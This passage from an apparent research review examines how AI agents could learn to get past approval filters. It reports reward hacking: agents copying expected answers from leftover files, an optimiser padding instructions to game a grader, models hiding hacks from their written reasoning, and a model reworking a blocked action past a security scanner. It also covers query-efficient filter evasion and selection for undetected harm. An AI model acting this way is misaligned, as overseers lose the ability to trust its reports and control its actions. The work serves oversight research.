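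RayS makes a stronger assumption about the solution, considering only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down. It begins by moving all pixels the same way, then reverses large blocks of them, then smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. This works well because neighbouring pixels often influence the label in the same way. Choosing a direction for a whole block at once takes far fewer queries than treating more than 100,000 pixel values separately.

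Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose the first direction using the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail and their earlier findings about which kinds of detail classifiers are most sensitive to. Computing this direction takes no queries. On a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness, the boundary was on average 0.078 away along this direction, compared with 0.518 along the direction from which RayS starts. The goal was a change of at most 0.05, so the new search started much closer to its goal than RayS did.

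With a limit of 3,000 queries per image, successful searches took a median of 252 queries with RayS, 100 with a successor, ADBA, and between 39 and 48 with two versions of the new method. The experiment allowed larger changes to the images than the 8/255 (about 0.03) allowed by Debenedetti and colleagues, so part of the difference from their figures reflects an easier target. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods within the experiment. With a limit of 50 queries, RayS succeeded on 16.5% of images and the new method on up to 55%. One version succeeded on 37% within 10 queries, although the researchers had chosen its main setting beforehand as the value that worked best on average.

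Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services. With the same limit on changes to the image, the self-tuning version succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. But any wrong label counted as a success, and these services have many possible labels, whereas an approval filter has only two possible answers.

A commercial detector of sexual images, which is closer to an approval filter than an ImageNet classifier is, was harder to evade. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran the RayS search against it, the changes they reported were four times as large as those they had required on ImageNet, though the pictures kept their sexual content. They suspected that the image format was partly responsible. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, and many of the tiny adjustments the search relies on are smaller than one step.

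### Malware, fraud and content moderation

A searcher can change an image slightly without changing what it shows, but a small change to a program, payment or sentence may alter what it does or means. Tests on classifiers for these are therefore closer to an agent's situation than tests on image classifiers.

The lowest query counts come from malware detection. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides how to modify a malicious Android app and when to submit it to a detector. The program inserts pieces of code from harmless apps and removes nothing, so the malicious behaviour survives. The researchers trained it against a stand-in detector, which they had trained on separate data, and then tested it on the real target. There it could make at most 20 queries per app, and each returned only a label.

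When the stand-in had the same design as the target and read the same features of an app, 96.6% of the malicious apps got through, after an average of 3.6 queries. Across all 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, 78.8% got through, after an average of 7.4 queries. Even when the two differed in design, features and period of training data, 73% got through. The query counts exclude those the program sent to the stand-in while it practised.

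McFadden and colleagues also measured how much the target's verdicts helped. When they took apps that had already fooled the stand-in and submitted them unchanged to the target, 43.3% passed. With access to verdicts, the same trained program exceeded this rate within three queries on average. Even a version that picked its modifications at random succeeded on 59.4% of apps within 20 queries. Retrying until something passed was thus more effective than preparation without feedback, and preparation combined with feedback was more effective than either.

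A general-purpose search can still need thousands of queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested HopSkipJump on a malware detector with added defences. The search succeeded in 18.7% of cases and used 1,923 queries on average. The detectors and conditions differed from those in the REPLICANT tests, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of practice. The comparison does show that the domain alone is a poor guide to how many queries a search will need.

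Card fraud also resembles an agent's position in that every query is a real attempt. A fraudster can't test a payment without making it, and if the bank blocks the payment, it may block the card too. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that search methods for attacking image classifiers fit this problem badly. These methods use about as many queries on the hundredth attack as on the first. They also try to keep changes invisible to people, although nobody will look at most payments. Finally, they require the attacker to know every feature of the starting point, but a fraudster usually doesn't know the card's payment history, which the detector takes into account.

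Lunghi and colleagues instead trained a program that learned only from which of its own payments the detector accepted. They compared it with a program that imitated genuine payments and received no feedback. In simulated card data, with the histories of the customer and the payment terminal hidden, the results depended almost entirely on the type of detector:

| Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation without feedback |
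|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |

The percentages are average success rates over all attempts up to that point. Feedback almost tripled the success rate against the neural network. Against the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, 4,000 verdicts barely raised the success rate, and about 2,900 of the attempts were blocked. The two detectors had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud.

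Knowledge of genuine payments could also help a fraudster more than feedback. When the fraudster controlled every feature of a payment, the learning program succeeded in 75% of its first 4,000 attempts against the random forest, while imitating genuine payments succeeded 86% of the time without using any verdicts. These rates don't apply to a real bank, because the detectors were simplified and the data contained as many frauds as genuine payments.

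Content moderation is the closest parallel, because both the classifier and the searcher can be language models. In *HateBench* (2025), most of the search methods needed more than 100 queries to alter one hateful text enough to pass a detector. Human readers judged a sample of the altered texts. Excluding a method that simply paraphrased, 71% to 100% of each method's sampled texts were still hateful. The rest passed because they were no longer hateful, so they were not evasions.

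In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) count a rewritten text as a success only if it gets past the moderator and a second model judges that its harmful meaning is still recognisable. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past platforms' moderation but that users later reported, and sorted them into 229 groups by meaning and style of disguise. For each group, a language model wrote a rewriting strategy, then revised it based on which rewritten texts had passed and which had kept their meaning. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten texts succeeded against seven of the strongest language models available at the time. The success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

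The twelve rounds can involve many more than twelve queries, since a group contains about 22 posts on average and a single round can test many of them. Feedback also can't account for all of the 80.3%, since every post had already evaded one moderation system before the experiment began. The shape of the curve is more informative than its height because it shows that a language model that reads verdicts and revises a general strategy gets most of its improvement from the first few revisions.

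### How far the counts apply to agents

Agents rarely have thousands of attempts, and some systems, such as Codex, stop a run after repeated rejections. An agent could not carry out the 2005 spam searches or most of the image searches within one session. Searches that succeed within 10 or 20 queries are a more realistic comparison, but their speed depends on conditions that an agent may not have.

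Searches against real classifiers have needed changes that are known to preserve the goal. Adding code to a malicious app leaves its behaviour intact, and shifting a photograph's brightness slightly leaves it recognisable. An agent that rewrites a rejected command doesn't know in advance that the new version will still achieve its goal. Most of the searches also faced a classifier that judged each input without the context that an approval filter considers.

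The other condition is preparation. RayS and the search by Liu and colleagues build in already known facts about images, and REPLICANT was first trained on a stand-in classifier. The number of queries sent to the target therefore measures only the last part of the learning. An agent's preparation could come from general knowledge or from training. If a filter runs during the agent's training, its verdicts can serve the same purpose as the stand-in's. The malware results suggest that such practice could carry over to a filter of a different design, although they come from a program that chooses from a fixed list of code fragments, which is a much narrower learner than a language model.

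Most of the image and spam searches continue until the change to the input is small, whereas an agent can stop at the first accepted action that finishes the task. Their counts may therefore overstate the number of attempts an agent needs. They may also understate it, because an agent lacks safe, free test queries.

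## How language-model agents learn from rejections

Researchers have observed language models learning from rejections within a session, through stored memory, and during training. But most experiments used graders or scoring rules rather than approval filters, and few established whether the agent had fixed a fault or hidden it.

### Within a session

Each rejection adds to the text that the model reads before its next step. Suppose an approval filter rejects the upload of a sales report, then rejects it again under a new file name. The model can now read both attempts and infer that the file name is probably not the reason.

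*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system much like an approval loop. One language model, the optimiser, proposes changes to the instructions of a working agent, such as one that reviews contracts. Each proposal goes through mechanical checks, and then a second language model, the Teacher, accepts or rejects it. A rejection goes back to the optimiser with the reason. The optimiser gets up to three attempts in the same conversation, so it still has the objections to its earlier drafts. If the third attempt fails, the system abandons the change.

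Wahi let the optimiser see the Teacher's earlier objections because this makes revision efficient, but lists it as one of the system's weaknesses. Each round gives the optimiser more information about what this Teacher will accept. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it "may simply be better targeted at the Teacher". Wahi set the limit of three attempts partly to contain this problem, but did not measure how often it occurred.

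The Teacher's approval was weak evidence that a change was good. In about fifty rounds of changes, the system's automatic checks stopped or reversed 13. Six of these had made the agent worse after the Teacher approved them, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Two other rejections came from a mismatch between the optimiser's written guidance and a mechanical check that Wahi had written separately. The guidance allowed up to three new examples in one change, but the check rejected any change with more than one. An optimiser that followed the guidance exactly could learn the real limit only by having a change rejected.

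Wahi measured one clear case of an optimiser learning to pass the grader instead of doing the task better. The grader compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain terms. Nobody had told the optimiser about this weighting, but it rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

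Wahi's optimiser starts each new round of changes with no memory of the previous ones, but this lesson persisted because the boilerplate was in the agent's instructions, which carry over between rounds.

### Across sessions

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent that keeps notes for later sessions can learn about requirements it cannot see. In each of ten tasks, a simulated investor has a trading strategy in mind and reveals details only when asked. The agent must find market data, simulate how the strategy would have performed in the past, and deliver a report. An evaluator scores the work from 0 to 4 on each of 37 points and accepts it only if the investor is satisfied and 15 of those scores reach a minimum.

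The agent was Claude Code with a memory that persisted between sessions. After each session, a review step could edit the memory based on the evaluator's report. The agent failed all ten tasks on the first attempt, but the evaluator eventually accepted its work on all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task (range 12 to 132, 506 in total). In the latest round of practice, 115 of 155 review steps (74%) changed the memory. For example, the agent learned to include a log of trades with prices and a table specifying each part of the strategy.

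Progress was uneven. On the median task, the agent at first missed an average of 6.3 of the 15 minimum scores per session, compared with 2.6 in the five sessions before acceptance. In three of the shorter runs, it did no better just before acceptance than at the start, then met all 15 minimums in a single step.

Besides each rejection, the agent saw every score, usually with the evidence behind it. Cao and colleagues withheld the reasons for nearly all scores on data and strategy, because those reasons would have revealed what the investor wanted. These scores seem to have been the hardest to raise. In seven of the ten tasks, the last requirement the agent met was one whose score came without a reason. In six of those, the requirement was that the strategy be precise enough to carry out without guesswork. The agent could apparently use the scores and the investor's remarks to work out what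 was missing, although it needed many sessions to do so.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that scores can reveal the hidden strategy over repeated attempts. A single report of 37 scores, each with five possible values, can carry up to 37 × log₂ 5, or about 86 bits. The strategy is one of about 3.8 million, so identifying it takes only about 22 bits, excluding its numerical settings. In principle, one report could therefore be enough. The agent needed dozens of sessions, presumably because much of the difficulty lay in doing the work and because its notes captured only a fraction of the information in the scores. A real agent facing an approval filter will probably also need far more verdicts than the theoretical minimum.

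The experiment shows that an agent can infer hidden requirements from feedback and carry them into later sessions. It does not show evasion, because the hidden information is the investor's own strategy, and an agent that infers it comes closer to what the investor wants. Programs also check the reported returns against the trades the agent delivers. How much the memory contributed is unclear. Claude Code without a memory failed all 30 of its sessions, but it had only three attempts at each task, and the fastest success with a memory took 12.

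The same kind of memory could store an approval filter's verdicts. An agent with a note that the filter blocks files with a sheet named "customers" could leave the sheet out next time or rename it. Either way, the filter would accept the agent's first proposal, and the filter's log for that session would contain no rejection to investigate.

### Approval as a reward

Training can produce the same habits without any notes. Suppose a developer gives an attempt a reward *R* of 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if the filter rejects it. The policy-gradient update, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, then changes the model's weights in proportion to

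(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*)

where *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model makes attempt *a* at task *x*, and *b* is the average reward. The last factor, ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*), is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more likely. An accepted attempt scores above the average, so the update makes it more likely, and a rejected attempt becomes less likely. The formula contains no term for the reason behind the verdict. The model needs no belief about the filter and does not even have to know that one exists.

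In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and *b* is the average reward of that group. Suppose it tries eight times to send the sales report, and the filter rejects five attempts and accepts three. Two of the accepted attempts leave out the home addresses, and one hides them. The average reward is 3/8, so each accepted attempt scores 5/8 above the average. GRPO rescales these differences by the same factor for the whole group, so the update reinforces the attempt that hides the addresses as strongly as each attempt that leaves them out.

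If the filter accepts all eight attempts, none scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the filter's verdicts. At the 99.1% approval rate that Trębacz and colleagues measured in real traffic, about 93% of groups of eight would be accepted in full. The verdicts would affect the model's learning more on tasks where the filter often rejects attempts.

### What selection leaves behind

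The figures for Codex's reviewer can illustrate the result of selecting for approval, although Trębacz and colleagues do not describe training an agent on its verdicts. This example assumes that 10% of a model's attempts are harmful, and that the filter catches 90.3% of the harmful attempts and accepts 99.1% of the others. The 90.3% figure comes from synthetic overeager actions. The 99.1% figure is the approval rate for all real requests, used here in place of the rate on acceptable ones. The example also assumes that the filter's misses are consistent, so that it always accepts some kinds of harmful action and always rejects the others.

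| Kind of attempt | Share of all attempts | Share the filter accepts | Share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 90% | 99.1% | 98.92% |
| Harmful, of a kind the filter catches | 9.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, of a kind the filter misses | 0.97% | 100% | 1.08% |

About 1.1% of the accepted attempts are harmful, compared with 10% of all attempts. Selection has removed almost nine tenths of the harm, but all the harm that remains is the kind the filter misses. If the model came to produce only attempts like the accepted ones, the filter's miss rate on this model's harmful actions would rise from 9.7% to 100%. The filter's log would still look better than before, because it would show hardly any rejections.

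The assumption that misses are consistent matters a great deal. If each miss were random, a second round of selection would reduce the harmful share again, to about 0.1%. Real filters are probably in between, because a model that reviews actions has both systematic weaknesses and random variation.

Harmful attempts can also become more common if they finish the task more often than acceptable ones. Suppose the reward requires both approval and a finished task, and that harmful attempts of the kind the filter misses finish it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for acceptable attempts. Each round that reselects attempts in proportion to their reward then multiplies the ratio of harmful to acceptable attempts by 1.2. Ignoring false alarms, the harmful share grows from 1.1% to about 6% after ten rounds and to about half after 25. One such round may correspond to many training updates, but the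 harmful share still grows.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for such changes. Let *s* measure how far an attempt shows some trait, and let *ω* be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that an observer can read off the attempt itself, the change in its average level is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

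This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if attempts with that trait tend to gain probability, even if the reward is not defined in terms of it. In the selection example, the covariance for harmful actions that the filter misses is 0.0011, so their share rises slightly, from 0.97% to 1.08%, while harmful actions as a whole become much rarer.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question in the main conditions came with a hint that suggested an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When tested on questions with wrong hints, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every hint. Following hints had often earned them the reward during training. The formula closely tracked the change in their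 behavior over 100 updates.

In a simulation with 512 tasks and 16 possible attempts at each, an unrewarded trait spread when it tended to accompany success and declined when it tended to accompany failure. It could not spread if none of the attempts had it. A model that never tries a disguise therefore cannot receive a reward for one, but a model trained on a large part of the internet will probably try one eventually.

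The table treats each kind of attempt separately, but language models generalise. If the filter rejects blatant data theft, the model may also become less inclined to subtle theft, and the harmful share would fall below 1.1%. It may instead learn only that blatant theft fails. The Price equation holds in both cases because *ω* measures how training changed each attempt's probability, but the equation does not predict which case will occur. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

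### A penalty on written reasoning

Google saw this kind of selection by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly covered the written reasoning too.

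Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

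If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Open hacking therefore declined much less than the 61% fall in the terminology suggests.

In approval-filter terms, giving up the shortcut would have been a repair, and leaving it out of the reasoning was an evasion. Either would have avoided the penalty, but only the evasion kept the benefit of the shortcut. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, had already found that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat could learn to hide it and keep cheating.

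Dragan and Popa (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026) give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect may differ in other companies' models. Cheng (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

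An approval filter could create the same pressure if it read the agent's reasoning and the filter's verdicts affected the agent's reward. The filters in Codex and Claude Code do not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning, so their verdicts could not penalise that reasoning directly.

### Telling repair from evasion

Wahi faced a similar problem in deciding whether a new instruction reflected a real principle or merely fitted the test cases. The criterion was whether the instruction would still be correct with entirely different test cases. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but an identically worded limit fails if the optimiser inferred it from three cases that happened to exceed it.

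An equivalent test for an approval filter asks whether a revision would still be an improvement if a different filter replaced the current one. Deleting the home addresses from the sales report would pass this test, but renaming the sheet that contains them would not. As with Wahi's criterion, somebody has to judge the content of the change.

Testing on new cases may not reveal that an optimiser has learned to fool its grader. In the largest set, which had 100 cases, Wahi let the optimiser learn from 81 and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases and by 10.5 on the 19, so the optimiser had probably not just memorised the cases it had seen. But the same grader scored both groups, and a disguise that fools a grader will usually fool it on new cases too.

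Measuring the fault separately from the approval is more reliable. Wahi could tell that the boilerplate was a disguise because the agent's pass rate more than tripled while its precision in finding defects stayed the same. Google could detect the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. For an approval filter, an auditor could inspect a sample of accepted revisions for the original fault, or the operator could run a second check whose verdicts the agent never sees.

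The agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages them from drifting far from their original behaviour, learned to hack their tasks while their written reasoning described solving them honestly. An auditor who read only the reasoning could easily conclude that an agent had fixed a problem when it had only evaded the filter.

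Auditing revisions also misses any disguise an agent uses in its first proposal, as it may do once it has learned the disguise from its notes or training. To catch these cases, the auditor has to sample from all accepted actions, most of which never had a fault.

### Agents that nobody set up to evade

Most of the direct evidence on evasion comes from deliberate searches for ways to evade filters. Trębacz and colleagues report that automated and human testers looking for weaknesses found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands. The paper gives no figures from OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary Codex sessions for attempts to game the reviewer.

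Agents with ordinary tasks sometimes exploit their tests. Wahi tested agents on contract analysis, and some of them found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed 100% of the cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. Wahi noticed the copying because one case contained an authoring mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly. Nobody had asked the agents to cheat, but they did so by copying answers rather than by learning from rejections.

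Models can also take oversight into account without being asked. OpenAI has published examples of this. In one, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone would notice if it did, concludes that its tool calls are visible, and decides to comply. In another, a model speculates about hidden tests that might run after it submits its work. These examples show that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

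The closest case to evading an approval filter is still the incident at OpenAI in which a model reworked a blocked action to get past a security scanner, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

The published counts of what agents do after a rejection are too small to show how often agents evade the filter. In the Codex snapshot, the agent continued by another route after four of seven rejections. Even if an auditor had inspected all four continuations and found only repairs, the true share of evasions could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 accepted revisions with no evasions. At the rate in the snapshot, Codex would have to take about 750,000 actions to produce that many.

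## Giving or withholding the reason for a rejection

When an approval filter rejects the upload of the sales report, it can include the reason, such as that the file contains customers' home addresses. An honest agent can then delete the addresses and send the rest. But an agent that is trying to get any version past the filter also learns what to disguise.

The effect of giving a reason depends heavily on whether it identifies the harm, here the home addresses, or the clue that gave the harm away, such as a sheet titled "customers". Identifying the clue is more useful for evading the filter than for fixing the harm, because the agent can rename the sheet and leave the addresses in place.

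### What a reason adds to a verdict

Suppose a filter has *K* rules, rejects a share *p* of requests, and names the rule that each rejected action broke. Only rejections come with a reason, so the verdict and the reason together carry on average at most

*H*(*p*) + *p* log₂ *K*

bits. The policies tested in *LEANGUARD* contain 45 rules. Naming one of them can add up to log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, to a verdict that carries at most 1 bit on average.

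Giving reasons for rejections reveals more per request when the filter rejects more often. For ordinary work at the rejection rate in the Codex snapshot, naming one of 45 rules would raise the average information an agent gets from 0.08 bit per request to at most 0.13. An agent that deliberately searches for the decision boundary and has half its requests rejected could get up to 3.7 bits per request instead of 1.

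Stated reasons also reduce the number of queries the agent needs. Suppose an action breaks exactly one of the filter's 45 rules, all equally likely, and each rule depends on a separate feature of the action. If the rejection names the rule, the agent doesn't have to search for the cause. With bare rejections, an agent that changes one feature at a time needs about 23 attempts on average to find it. An agent that can change many features at once, halving the list of possible causes each time, needs at most 6.

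A reason of this kind conveys at most 5.5 bits. The 45 rules cover three businesses, and an agent in the retail business faces only 17 of them, which lowers the maximum to 4.1 bits. A free-text reason has no comparable limit. If the agent is told that payments above $500 need approval, it immediately learns a threshold that it would otherwise need about ten queries to find.

### A trial with exact rules

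*LEANGUARD* (November 2026) has the fullest comparison of bare and explained rejections. Its researchers wrote the policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that their filter accepts an action only if the policy allows it. The filter relies on the company's database and a log of earlier events, and ignores the agent's own claims.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. They attempted each task once without a filter, once with rejections that gave no reason, and once with rejections that named the failed rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

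| | No filter | Bare rejection | Failed rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later recovered | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried the action out, so every recovery is a repair. Giving agents the reason for a rejection raised the share of blocked actions they recovered to 9.1%, from 5.5% without a reason (*p* = 0.02). It also reduced the share of rejections after which agents resubmitted the same call and had it rejected again, from 30% to 22%.

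The gain in completed tasks could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). Four of the five models did better with reasons, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Reasons can't explain most of that fall. The largest model solved 43 tasks only with bare rejections, and in 35 of those the agent in the other condition never received a rejection. Agents repaired rejected actions more often when given reasons, but the repairs were apparently no more likely to lead to a completed task (35 of 48 with reasons, 26 of 34 without).

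The trial was unlikely to detect evasion because the agents were trying to serve customers and the rules were exact. For instance, a confirmation counted only if it matched the precise action and came through a separate confirmation screen, which a model simulated. An agent could not satisfy that rule by rewording its request.

Disguises could work only where the formal rules did not fully cover the benchmark's written policy. The model judge checked for accepted actions that broke this policy, and flagged slightly more runs when agents received reasons for rejections than when they did not. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.30). The researchers also audited the flagged runs and found that the judge had sometimes missed evidence available to the filter. The result does not show that reasons encouraged violations, but it does not rule out a small effect.

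The researchers also ran attacks from a second benchmark, in which someone tries to turn the agent against its task. With the filter and its reasons, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the 289 attacks of all kinds that still succeeded, the filter had accepted no action that changed anything, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. However, the researchers did not test rejections without reasons, and the agents had no permission to change anything, so an attacker who learned from the reasons would have found no loophole to use.

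### Trials with less exact filters

Most approval filters depend on a language model's judgement, so their rules are less exact. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, tested a mixture of the two approaches. A language model answers five fixed questions about each proposed action, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The researchers reran 70 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's data, with three kinds of response to a rejected action:

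| Response to a rejected action | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a rejection that still completed the task | Runs with a rejection that had another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which condition failed | 42 of 70 | 0 | 50% | 56% |
| "Tool call denied" | 37 of 70 | 0 | 33% | 70% |
| No message | 35 of 70 | 2 | 35% | 77% |

The pattern agrees with the customer-service trial, although with 70 cases the differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. The attackers' instructions came from fixed templates, so the experiment does not show how an attacker could use the reasons for rejection.

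Telling the agent what to do next may help more than telling it what went wrong. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts a company's manual into formal rules. When an agent attempts a forbidden action, the filter returns the rule that the action breaks and an exact call that the rules allow. An agent based on Gemma 4 succeeded in all five runs on 16% of retail tasks without a filter, 19% to 21% with three other filters, and 40% with *MENTOR*'s. Agents under the other filters often kept repeating blocked calls. The filters also differ in how they identify forbidden actions, so the suggestions may account for only part of the gap.

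Giving a reason for a rejection doesn't help if the filter fails to detect the fault. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave a desktop agent 45 tasks, each with a safe solution and a tempting unsafe shortcut. The filter, a general-purpose model, briefly explained each rejection and allowed two retries. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The same filter labeled single actions from similar tasks correctly only half the time.

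Inviting an agent to revise its plan can also let more attacks through. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that can approve a plan, refuse it, or return it to the agent with written feedback. They tested the filter model before and after training it on examples of all three responses. Averaged over four agents facing planted instructions, the training raised task completion from 26% to 69%, but it also raised the attackers' success rate from 5.5% to 10.4%. Without any filter, attackers succeeded 74% of the time. Both versions of the filter gave feedback, but the trained one refused far less often, so the result measures the risk of allowing more revisions, and only indirectly the risk of giving reasons.

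Detailed feedback can make an agent give up. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which studies recovery from tool faults rather than from rejections, compared a guided message with a neutral one. The agents that did worse with guidance still had six tools available and used none of them. They may have been following the guided message, which told them to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

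### How explanations give away a rule

None of these trials included an agent that tried to exploit the reasons. Theory and experiments on image classifiers give a better idea of what such an agent could gain. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations based on gradients. A gradient shows how much the model's output would change if each input feature increased slightly, and many tools use it to highlight the features that mattered most.

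For a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals all of them. With only accept/reject verdicts, Lowd and Meek's search needs roughly 1,000 queries for 100 features, or about ten per feature. A searcher who receives gradients needs one query for the weights and about ten more to find the threshold.

Milli and colleagues extended the result to a neural network with one layer of *h* hidden units. Each unit switches on at its own flat boundary, and the gradient is constant between these boundaries. The searcher picks a line through the space of inputs and uses bisection to find the points where the gradient changes. At each point, one unit switches on or off, and the difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, up to their sign. A second, shorter step determines the signs.

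The procedure takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, regardless of the number of features, *d*. If each query returned only the model's numerical output, the number of queries would grow with *d* × *h*. The reduction can be just as large in practice. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradients to copy a classifier of handwritten digits to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 labels. The reduction was about tenfold on two larger networks.

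A one-sentence reason for a rejection reveals far less about an approval filter than a gradient does. The sentence typically names one feature without its weight, and if a language model wrote it, it may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict. That inaccuracy limits what an agent searching for a way past the filter can learn, but it may also lead an honest agent to fix the wrong thing.

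### When secrecy hurts the filter

These results seem to favour saying nothing. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter their features to obtain a better decision, shows that secrecy can also increase the decision maker's own errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a bank that keeps its lending rule *f* secret. Applicants form an estimate *f̂* from the decisions they hear about, and adjust their applications to fit the estimate. The price of opacity is

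err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where the first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they know the real rule. If the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only those with 5 or more will repay. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 2 points without becoming more likely to repay. The bank expects this and sets the threshold at 7. If it publishes the threshold, everyone who starts at 5 or more reaches 7, and the bank makes no errors.

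Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 6.9. Those with scores between 5 and 6.9 raise them to exactly 6.9 and fail, while those just above 6.9 leave theirs unchanged and fail too. The bank turns away every good applicant between 5 and 7, or 20% of all applicants, although the estimated and real thresholds give different results for only 1% of the original scores. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small mistakes can grow in this way, because applicants gather where they believe the threshold is. An estimate of 7.1 would have done little damage, since the bank would have lost only 1% of applicants.

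Secrecy can also help. Suppose the bank did not anticipate gaming and set the threshold at 5. If it publishes this rule, applicants with scores between 3 and 5 raise them and get loans they won't repay, giving the bank an error rate of 20%. If they believe the threshold is 4.9, they raise their scores only that far, and the bank rejects them and makes no errors. In these examples, secrecy helps the bank when its rule doesn't account for gaming but hurts when the rule was designed to withstand it.

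Unlike these applicants, an agent can usually try again. After failing at 4.9 or 6.9 it can go a little further, so both the benefit and the harm of secrecy shrink with each attempt. People can also uncover a secret rule in other ways. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in which members of the public donated their data to reverse engineer SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit score. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that hiding the current rule can backfire over repeated rounds too, when people respond to a weighted average of past rules.

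Later work studies partial disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a decision maker that releases true but incomplete information, which can help qualified applicants pass without helping the unqualified. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider a system that regulators require to disclose part of its rule. The system chooses the rule and the disclosed part together, because the disclosed part affects how people respond.

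It makes most sense for an approval filter to disclose requirements that an acceptable action can easily meet and a harmful one cannot. For example, telling an agent that an exchange needs the customer's confirmation helps the agent only if the customer wants the exchange. A requirement about a sheet's title is a poor candidate for disclosure, because the agent can change the title whether or not the file is safe to send.

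### Why the verdict itself is hard to hide

An operator could also try to hide the verdict, which is practical against spam. Graham-Cumming lists the ways a spammer could find out whether a message had arrived: bounce messages, errors from the receiving mail server, and remote images like those in his own test. Blocking them all defeats any attack that depends on feedback, and ordinary senders lose little except the notice that a message has failed.

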